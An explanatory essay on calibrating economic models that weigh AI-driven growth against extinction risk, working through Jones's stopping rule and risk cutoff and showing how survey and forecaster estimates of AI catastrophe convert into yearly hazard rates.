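# Calibrating models of AI growth and catastrophe risk, and how fragile their conclusions are

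## The decision these models describe and the numbers they need

Growth-risk models are economic models that weigh what advanced AI could add to people's incomes or health against the chance that it kills everyone or does comparable damage. Most of them have a "social planner", an imagined decision-maker who adds up everyone's expected welfare under each option and picks the option with the highest total. Depending on the model, the planner chooses whether to build the AI, how long to run it, or when to launch it.

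The recommendations differ widely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that very little extinction risk is worth accepting if extra income loses value quickly enough as people get richer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to launch superintelligence and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

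A single model can give both kinds of answer. Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist, asked when society should continue with AI and when it should stop, first in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Under log utility, a common assumption about how people value income, the planner in Jones's model runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption per person rises 55-fold over that period, and the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly chance is 2% instead, the planner switches the AI off at once.

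In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones called the one-in-three figure surprising and cautioned that none of the results are predictions or prescriptions. Jones writes that our uncertainty surely includes both 1% and 2%, and describes the two values as "completely made up".

So the advice depends on calibration, which means choosing a model's parameter values from outside evidence or judgment instead of estimating them within the model. One has to build the model to see which values matter and why a change from 1% to 2% matters so much.

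### How long to run the AI

In Jones's first model the planner chooses one number, T, the years to leave the AI on. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at rate g while the AI runs, so it ends at c₀e^(gT). The probability that humanity survives is

S(T) = e^(−δT)

where δ is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Summing the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which here is just δ times T. The probability of catastrophe over the period is 1 − e^(−H). Forty years at 1% a year make H = 0.4 and a probability of 33%. It comes out below 40% because the danger in year 30, say, only threatens a world that got through the first 29.

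In this model, all the growth and all the danger arrive in one moment, and the survivors consume the same amount forever. When Jones presented it in a 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton series, he described T as an intensity of use that the audience could think of as years. Tom Houlden points out in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a walk-through for non-economists, that the model has no other source of growth, so incomes stay constant once the AI is off.

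To compare a richer world with a dead one, the planner needs a utility function, which converts consumption into welfare. Jones uses a form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), otherwise

Here γ is the curvature of utility, or how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, utility is logarithmic and welfare rises without limit, though ever more slowly. With γ above 1, welfare has a ceiling of ū. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero, so ū also determines how much better than death an ordinary life is.

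Expected welfare is then the chance of survival times the welfare of the survivors:

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

N is the number of people, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare. Both multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best T. A larger population increases the loss from a catastrophe and the gain from growth in the same proportion.

What does a little more running time do? Survival falls at the proportional rate δ. Consumption rises at rate g, and this raises utility at the proportional rate g × u′(c)c/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Jones defines v(c) as u(c)/(u′(c)c), the inverse of that last fraction, so the gain is g/v(c). Running the AI for longer pays as long as g/v(c) is larger than δ, and the planner stops when

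v(c) = g/δ

The variable v is the value of one more year of life, measured in years of average consumption. It equals the welfare in one year of life, u(c), divided by u′(c) to convert it into units of consumption, and divided again by c to express it as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. The stopping rule is to run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar adds less to their welfare while a year of life adds more, so the planner eventually stops the AI.

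Today v is about 6. With log utility and today's consumption set to 1, utility today is also 6. Log 1 is zero, so ū must be 6. One year of 10% growth adds 0.1 to utility, a gain of 1.67%. That gain is worth a 1% chance of extinction that year, but not a 2% chance. Later years would only be worse, so at 2% the AI is never switched on. The conclusion reverses only because the two made-up hazards lie on either side of g/v, which is 10% divided by 6.

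At a hazard of 1%, the planner keeps going until v reaches 10. Under log utility v is 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4. That takes 40 years at 10% growth and multiplies consumption by e⁴, or about 55.

Jones reports only the two hazards, which makes the switch look more like a cliff than it is. Working through the same formula for values in between gives a slope, though a steep one:

| Yearly hazard | Years the AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
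|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 1.2 million | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.2% | 23 | 10 | 24% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 1 | 0% |

In the top row, oddly, halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% makes the planner accept a larger total chance of extinction, because the planner runs the safer AI for much longer. With log utility the accepted cumulative hazard is 1 − 6δ/g, so as the yearly hazard shrinks toward zero, the total probability of extinction climbs toward 63%. Few people would defend that as policy. The result comes from log utility, under which another doubling of income is always worth having. With γ at 2 and a 1% hazard, the planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% total risk.

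### Why a year of life counts as six years of consumption

The figure of 6 comes from what people pay for safety. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency stresses that the VSL is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

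Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old, who has perhaps 40 years left, at $10 million, or $250,000 per year. That is 6.25 times annual consumption per person, which is around $40,000. Jones rounds the ratio to 6.

Both dollar figures are now out of date. The US Department of Transportation puts the VSL at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025 in the table of yearly values that updates its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Consumption per person had reached about $56,000 by 2023, according to Jones's companion paper on safety spending, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Redoing the division with the 2023 figures gives 5.9, so the ratio is close to its earlier value even though both of its parts have changed by a third or more.

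The models' use of the VSL is more of a stretch. People reveal a VSL when they buy smoke detectors or pay extra for a safer car, and the EPA notes that its rules typically cut the risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones's planner applies the same number to a risk of 1 in 100 a year, for everyone at once.

Still, v has an observable counterpart, and Jones uses it to calculate ū, which nobody can observe. If v is 6 at today's consumption, ū must be 6 under log utility and 7 when γ is 2. This is calibration in the strict sense of Dawkins, Srinivasan and Whalley's *Calibration* (2001), which describes it as calculating the parameter values that make a model consistent with data. Jones has no such data for δ.

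### Danger per year and danger per step

Researchers who study existential risk distinguish two kinds of hazard. A state hazard adds risk for each month or year spent at a given level of technology. A step hazard, also called transition risk, comes with each advance to a more capable system. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as an example of a state hazard, because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect them, the more likely it is that one hits. The danger from a step hazard does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

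*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models two kinds of hazard. State hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total risk from it is the area under the hazard curve over time, so moving faster along a fixed path reduces that risk by shortening the time spent in each dangerous state. Transition hazard rises with the speed of development, and in that case going faster could raise or lower risk.

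In the first model, Jones's δ is closer to a step hazard than a state hazard, even though it is given as a percentage per year, because each unit of growth carries a fixed amount of risk. The final level of consumption and the total risk depend only on the ratio of g to δ. A 1% hazard with 10% growth leads to a 55-fold rise in consumption and a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years. A 3% hazard with 30% growth leads to the same rise and the same risk in 13 years.

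These models also assume that no danger remains once the AI is off. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that the literature on this tradeoff works in static settings where stagnation is perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, stagnation is also risky.

### Build it or leave it

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble, a pure step hazard. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does. On adoption, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, which was a rate in the first model. If humanity survives, consumption grows faster forever. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive in each year.

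Call welfare without the AI W₀, and welfare with the AI, if nothing goes wrong, W₁. Death has a utility of zero, so adopting the AI is worth (1 − δ) × W₁ on average. That beats W₀ as long as

δ < 1 − W₀/W₁

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time extinction probability at which using the AI gives at least as much expected welfare as not using it.

Calculating the cutoff requires an effective discount rate, r = ρ − b + m. Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, b is the birth rate, which makes the population grow, and m is the mortality rate, which makes it shrink. Jones sets ρ − b and m to 1% each, so r is 2%, and one unit of utility per year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units today.

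Now let γ be 2. With consumption today at 1 and v at 6, the utility function becomes 7 − 1/c. It equals 6 today and can never pass 7. Unlimited wealth would make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now. Adding up over all future years, when consumption grows at rate g, gives

W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Without AI, growth is 2% a year, and W₀ = 350 − 25 = 325. With AI, growth is 10%, and W₁ = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The risk cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9%.

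The cutoff is so low because the planner has to risk all of the 325 in welfare that people would have under ordinary growth to gain another 16.7. Unlimited consumption from the first day would give people welfare of 350. Ordinary growth leaves them 25 short of that, because they spend the early decades below the ceiling, and ten percent growth removes two-thirds of the shortfall.

For other values of γ above 1, the same steps give

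W = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)], with ū = v + 1/(γ − 1)

and any of the inputs can change while the rest stay put. Jones's own table has a cutoff of 35% when γ is just above 1 and 1.9% when it is 3. If the AI also halves mortality, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises to 29%. (In slides from July 2025, Jones sums up the cases of γ = 2 and γ = 3 as "2% or less", but only the second fits that description.)

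Jones says that the second model sidesteps the need to calibrate the hazard, and the cutoff can be calculated without doing so. But anyone making a decision still has to compare the cutoff with an estimate of the actual risk. Jones's companion paper cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At exactly 5%, the two options are nearly tied, with adopting the AI worth 324.6 on average and leaving it alone worth 325. At 10%, adopting it is clearly worse.

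### Where each number comes from

The baseline inputs have very different origins.

| Input | Baseline value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a life-year (v) | 6 | Data: what people pay for small cuts in risk |
| Growth without AI | 2% a year | Data: US growth over the past 150 years |
| Mortality without AI | 1% a year | A round number, implying a life expectancy of 100 |
| Curvature of utility (γ) | 2 | Convention, with 1 and 3 as alternatives |
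| Time preference less births (ρ − b) | 1% a year | Assumption, partly an ethical one |
| Growth with AI | 10% a year | Judgment about what some observers think possible |
| One-time extinction risk | Compared with the cutoff | Elicited judgment, such as surveys of researchers |
| Yearly extinction hazard, first model | 1% or 2% | Nothing |
| Effect of safety spending or delay on risk | None | Left out of both models |

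Even the inputs based on data require judgment. The 2% growth rate without AI is a long historical average, and using it assumes that a future without AI would resemble the past. Both models also assume that this future has zero extinction risk. W₀ depends entirely on the counterfactual baseline, which consists of growth, mortality and catastrophe risk in a world where frontier AI is delayed or never built.

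The choice of curvature, γ, rests partly on earlier research and partly on judgment. Jones notes that a large literature in macroeconomics works with γ at 1 or above, but does not estimate it for this purpose. One of his reasons for preferring values above 1 is that a planner with γ at 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds "unappealing". That concern is sensible, but it means that a view about which recommendations are acceptable has helped to choose the input.

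Jones deliberately chooses a generous figure, 10%, for growth with AI. He says that reaching it in a standard model of innovation would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. The 4.9% cutoff is therefore the most risk that a planner who is already optimistic about growth would tolerate.

In both models, the planner can respond to the danger only by avoiding it. Jones acknowledges this and says it may be best to hold the AI back until further work can no longer lower the risk, after which calculations like his apply. To include that option, a model needs a value for safety effectiveness, the amount of catastrophe risk that a given amount of safety spending or research removes. It also needs to specify what happens to the risk during the delay.

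In the companion paper, Jones assumes that AI will be built and asks how much to spend on making it safer. The answer depends mostly on two new parameters: the share of the extinction risk that spending could ever remove, and the fraction of that share that a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets both to 0.5. To test how much these choices matter, he varies the first from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 0.99, which covers nearly every logically possible value. He calls the other parameters, such as the value of life and γ, "more conventional".

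A rough calculation in the same paper shows how uncertain these inputs are. Jones multiplies three numbers to get a lower bound on the ratio of safety spending to consumption. In the March 2025 version, he takes the responsiveness of risk to spending to be 0.01 (a 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%), the extinction risk to be 1%, and the value of a remaining lifetime to be 180 years of consumption. The product is 1.8%. In slides from that July, he raises the responsiveness tenfold to 0.1, lowers the risk tenfold to 0.1%, and gets 1.8% again. The slides end with a list of open questions, including how large the catastrophic risk is and what evidence there is that spending reduces it.

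## Turning forecasts of AI catastrophe into hazard rates

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so a modeller who wants something better than Jones's made-up 1% and 2% has to start from people's forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Part of that gap is real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters consider different outcomes, cover different periods and make different assumptions about what companies and governments will do. A modeller has to establish the outcome, period and assumptions behind a forecast before using it in a formula.

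### Surveys of AI researchers

The median of 5% or 10% that Jones cites comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them about extinction in four ways. They asked nearly everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. The outcomes ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also asked nearly everyone one of three more direct questions, assigned at random.

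| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

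The median was higher for loss of control (10%) than for AI advances in general (5%), even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The share of respondents who said 10% or more was 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The 100-year limit did not change the median, so the typical respondent may not have had any particular period in mind.

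The team contacted about 20,000 researchers, and about 15% took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that worried researchers did not drive the result by responding in greater numbers. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

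A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found that 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with Grace's survey, because someone can put 5% on extinction and still worry more about disinformation, and 86% of Grace's respondents rated the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern. The 3% is a share of researchers, not a probability, so it cannot be converted into a hazard rate. The same is true of the finding that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, which Sandle (2026) reported in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

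Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a close variant of Grace's general extinction question before the event began, gave a median between 40% and 60%. They had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years after the researchers, and their version of the question specified "unimpeded" AI development. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the researchers' question from 241 models built by 33 developers. That 10% is hard to count as separate evidence because the models learned from human writing, which presumably included the human surveys.

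### Tournaments, panels and insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together experts on existential risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Excluding the few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90% ran from about one in a million to 37%.

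The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced. In May and June 2026, the panel made its newest forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

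| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimate the chance that a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. Multiplying the three gives a chance of near-extinction from AI. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong tournament records, gave a 25% chance of a misaligned AI taking over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first.

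People who expect AI to improve very quickly give much higher figures. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives a worked example with a 75% chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff. The takeoff lasts 18 months, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) fits an economic model of safety research and delay to that figure, and takes "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control.

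Several current and former employees of the leading AI companies gave estimates in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number, but Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful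 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Which catastrophe, and given what

In Jones's models the catastrophe kills everyone, but many of these forecasts are about something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two well-known estimates in full. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, estimated a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither statement mentions extinction, though people often repeat both numbers as estimates of extinction risk.

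Grace's question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how respondents divide their probability between the two. Some evidence suggests that literal extinction gets only a small part. Using the answer in Jones's model therefore requires an assumption about how good life would be for disempowered people. If half of a 5% forecast is extinction and the other half is disempowerment that leaves people with half their normal welfare, the expected loss is the same as from a 3.75% chance of extinction. Jones's risk cutoff for the build-or-leave decision is 4.9% when γ is 2, so this adjustment alone changes the decision from narrowly against building to in favor of it.

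The panel's threshold of 10% of humanity needs a bigger correction. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, four times the 3% for extinction. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its 10% forecast for the rapid scenario would imply a 2.5% chance of extinction. This estimate is crude because the ratio comes from a different group. The remaining 7.5% would cover catastrophes short of extinction that still kill at least 800 million people.

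Next comes the condition. *The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes p(doom), which usually means the probability of human extinction this century, from p(doom|TAI), the probability given that transformative AI arrives. (Transformative AI is AI that can do all economically valuable work better than humans.) A planner who is deciding whether to build the AI needs the conditional figure. If the catastrophe can only happen once the AI exists, then

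p(doom|TAI) = p(doom) / p(TAI)

with all three probabilities covering the same period. A forecaster who puts 5% on catastrophe within ten years, and thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI by then, is implicitly putting 10% on catastrophe if it arrives.

Assuming that the AI arrives should raise the estimated risk, or at least not lower it. But in Grace's survey, the mean was 9% for the question that assumes high-level machine intelligence and 16.2% for the general extinction question, which makes no such assumption. This is probably because respondents to the first question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, while respondents to the second entered a single number. The correction for p(TAI) is simple arithmetic, but a change in question format can easily have a larger effect.

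### From a probability to a yearly hazard

Once the event and the condition are clear, the rest is a logarithm. If the probability of catastrophe over a period is P, the cumulative hazard is

H = −ln(1 − P)

and dividing H by the length of the period gives the average hazard rate. For small probabilities H is close to P. At 10% it is 0.105, but at 75% it is 1.386.

A 10% forecast of catastrophe implies an average hazard of 1.05% a year if it covers the next ten years, but only 0.14% if it covers the 74 years to 2100. In Jones's first model, the planner never starts the AI if the yearly hazard is above 1.67%, which adds up to a 15% risk over a decade and 71% by 2100. The planner should therefore never start the AI if the forecast is 20% for the next decade, but should run it for a very long time if the forecast is 20% by 2100.

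The forecast's horizon also affects how much risk the planner accepts. With log utility and a 10% forecast for the next decade, the planner in the formula runs the AI for 35 years and accepts a 31% total chance of extinction. If the forecast is instead 10% by 2100, the planner runs it for 642 years and accepts 60%. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 4 years and accepts a 4.2% risk under the ten-year forecast, compared with 23 years and 3.2% under the 2100 forecast. The 642-year figure is absurd because it extends a forecast about this century across more than six centuries. The 35-year figure has the same problem, since a ten-year forecast contains no information about year 35.

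The same conversion for the main forecasts, taking each at face value, gives these averages:

| Forecast | Event | Period and condition | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.004 | 0.005% |
| 3%, AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.030 | 0.04% |
| 5%, AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 years | 0.051 | 0.05% |
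| 10%, expert panel, 2026 | Death of over 10% of people | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 0.105 | 0.14% |
| 25%, Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takeover | By 2100 | 0.288 | 0.37% |
| Over 10%, Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 years | Over 0.105 | Over 1.05% |
| 70%, Williams, 2026 | Extinction | 3 years, with no regulation or slowdown | 1.20 | 40% |
| 75%, AI Futures Project | Loss of control | 18-month takeoff at full speed | 1.39 | 92% |

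(A hazard rate of 92% a year does not mean a 92% chance of catastrophe within a year. That chance is 60%.)

The highest hazard in the table is almost 20,000 times the lowest, while the highest probability is only about 200 times the lowest, because the forecasts cover different lengths of time. People who expect very capable AI soon also tend to give short horizons, which concentrates their higher probabilities into a few years. Irving's 50% is not in the table because it has no horizon. Over ten years it would be a hazard of 6.9% a year, above the 1.67% line, but by 2100 it would be 0.94% a year, below the line.

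### Spreading the hazard over time

An average hazard rate doesn't show how the risk changes over time, but the panel's forecasts give a rough idea because the experts answered for three dates. In the rapid scenario, the cumulative hazard is 0.010 by the end of 2030, 0.051 by 2050 and 0.105 by 2100. Dividing the differences between those totals by the years between them gives a hazard of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. In the slow scenario, the hazard starts at about 0.02% a year, rises to 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and then falls back to 0.02%. The forecasts are medians for separate questions, so it's possible that no individual expert expects this pattern, but the experts as a group do not expect a constant hazard.

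Many forecasters think the danger comes mainly in the few years when AI overtakes people. Estimates of when that will happen vary. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects expected arrival dates for transformative AI from 2027 to 2047, including a Metaculus median of 2032 as of April 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel now updates its own dates for artificial general intelligence. Suppose a modeller takes a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2100 and puts all of it into the five years from 2032. The hazard is then 2.1% a year for those five years and zero in every other year.

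Because 2.1% is above 1.67%, Jones's stopping rule gives the answer that the planner should never start the AI. That answer is wrong here because the rule assumes the hazard will never fall. If the danger is over after five years, the decision is much more like the single gamble in Jones's second model. A 10% risk is too high for that gamble when γ is 2, but well below the cutoff of about 35% when γ is just above 1. So with nearly logarithmic utility, the same forecast of 10% by 2100 can lead to advice to run the AI for centuries, never start it, or take the gamble once.

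A forecast for only one takeoff speed, such as the 75% forecast, also doesn't determine how much of the danger is state hazard and how much is step hazard. Gan has both kinds. If the 1.386 of cumulative hazard in a full-speed takeoff were all state hazard, it would average 7.7% a month, and doubling the length of the takeoff would double the total, whereas if it were all step hazard, the total would stay the same.

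A monthly risk limit that sounds strict can be high by the standards of these models. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a cap of 1% existential risk a month for each frontier company. A single company at the cap would produce a hazard of 12% a year, about seven times the level at which Jones's planner refuses to begin. Over an 18-month takeoff, the chance of catastrophe would be 16%.

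### Forecasts that already assume safety work

Jones's model of safety spending starts from δ₀, the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything on reducing it. Survey respondents presumably forecast the risk that remains after the safety research they expect companies to do and the laws they expect governments to pass, so the median of their answers is not an estimate of δ₀.

Suppose a researcher believes the risk would be 10% with no safety work, expects safety work to halve it, and so answers 5%. Jones's baseline assumption is that spending can remove at most half the risk, so a modeller who enters 5% as δ₀ will conclude that enough spending could bring the risk down to 2.5%. But the researcher's 5% already includes everything that spending can do, so the modeller has counted its effect twice. The mistake also undervalues safety work as a whole, which appears to remove 2.5 percentage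 points of risk instead of the five the researcher expects.

Jones avoids the survey figures and sets δ₀ at 1%, trying values from 0 to 2%, a range he calls relatively conservative. All four medians in Grace's survey are above 2%, even though respondents were free to assume plenty of safety work. Jones is also slightly inconsistent about the period. The 1% is a risk "over the next two decades" in his rough calculation but "over the next decade or so" in the calibration, so the hazard is either 0.05% or 0.1% a year.

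Among the available forecasts, Williams's 70% comes closest to a no-mitigation figure because it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, but it still allows for any measures the companies take on their own. The full-speed 75% also includes some mitigation, because a lab at full speed in Gan's scenario puts 5% of its computing power into safety research.

Forecasters may even be assuming that people will follow the advice that the models are meant to inform. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If a forecast is low because it assumes people will slow AI development, a planner cannot use it to argue against slowing down.

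An ordinary forecast is the right kind for the build-or-leave gamble, because the planner needs to know the risk that remains after everyone has done the safety work they are going to do. This assumes that the decision to build does not change how much safety work they do.

### Mean, median and pooled odds

The method used to combine hundreds of answers into one number can matter as much as the wording of the question. For Grace's general extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. If we treat these as ten-year risks, although the question does not specify that period, the median implies a hazard rate of 0.5% a year and the mean implies 1.8%. The planner in Jones's model would run the AI at the first rate but not at the second.

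A third method pools the odds. It converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean (multiply all n of them together and take the nth root), and converts the result back into a probability. Consider five invented forecasters who answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%:

| Summary | Probability | Hazard per year, if over ten years | If the lowest answer were one in a million | If the highest answer were 99% |
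|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 17.2% | 1.9% | 17.2% | 25% |
| Pooled odds | 4.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 9.6% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer answers are. The mean depends heavily on the highest answers and hardly at all on whether the lowest is one in a thousand or one in a million. Pooled odds are sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. A single answer of zero makes the pooled result zero regardless of the other answers, so anyone who pools the odds from the 2022 tournament has to drop or replace the zeros first.

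For a one-time gamble, there is a good argument for using the mean, because expected welfare falls linearly as the probability of extinction rises. A planner who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right faces a risk equal to their mean, 17.2%. The argument depends on equal weights, and a planner with reason to distrust the outliers would not weight the forecasters equally. Pooled odds make more sense if the forecasters are all reading the same evidence with some error, and the errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. The median mainly guards against careless answers. Using the mean over many years is more complicated, because survival is evidence that the hazard was low.

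### How accurate the forecasts are

In the preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) caution that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and the answers support that caution. The respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance of machines that beat people at every task in 24 years, but put the same chance for every occupation at 93 years, although the two questions describe nearly the same achievement. The forecasts for these milestones also moved 13 to 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes has stayed at 5% since 2016, which might reflect a settled opinion or might just mean that people say 5% when they think something is unlikely but serious.

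One experiment supports that second reading. Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament, gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than other participants'. Grace replies in the FAQ that nobody appears to have repeated the result, and that a person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. The respondents who had thought hardest about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher answers. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it does not show that 5% is accurate.

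Forecasters have a track record on short-range questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2025, shows that participants had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year. The panel estimated that rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five, so anyone who gave a low risk because they expected slow progress has a reason to raise it, although errors on short-range questions don't prove that a forecast of extinction is wrong.

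Waiting for evidence will not help much either. Suppose someone thinks Jones's two hazards, 1% and 2% a year, are equally likely. The chance of a decade without catastrophe is 90% under the first and 82% under the second, so after ten safe years that person should be only 52% confident in the lower hazard. If Williams's conditions held, the same decade would be strong evidence against his 40% a year, since the chance of surviving it would be about 2%.

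### Why use them anyway

Grace describes AI Impacts' numbers as rough estimates, and says the right response is often to study the problem more carefully, not to act on the exact figures. The argument for using them is that any decision about AI already depends on some guess about the risk. A government that lets companies go ahead has in effect judged the danger acceptable, even if nobody wrote down a probability. Grace thinks the stated guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The estimates also disprove the once common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

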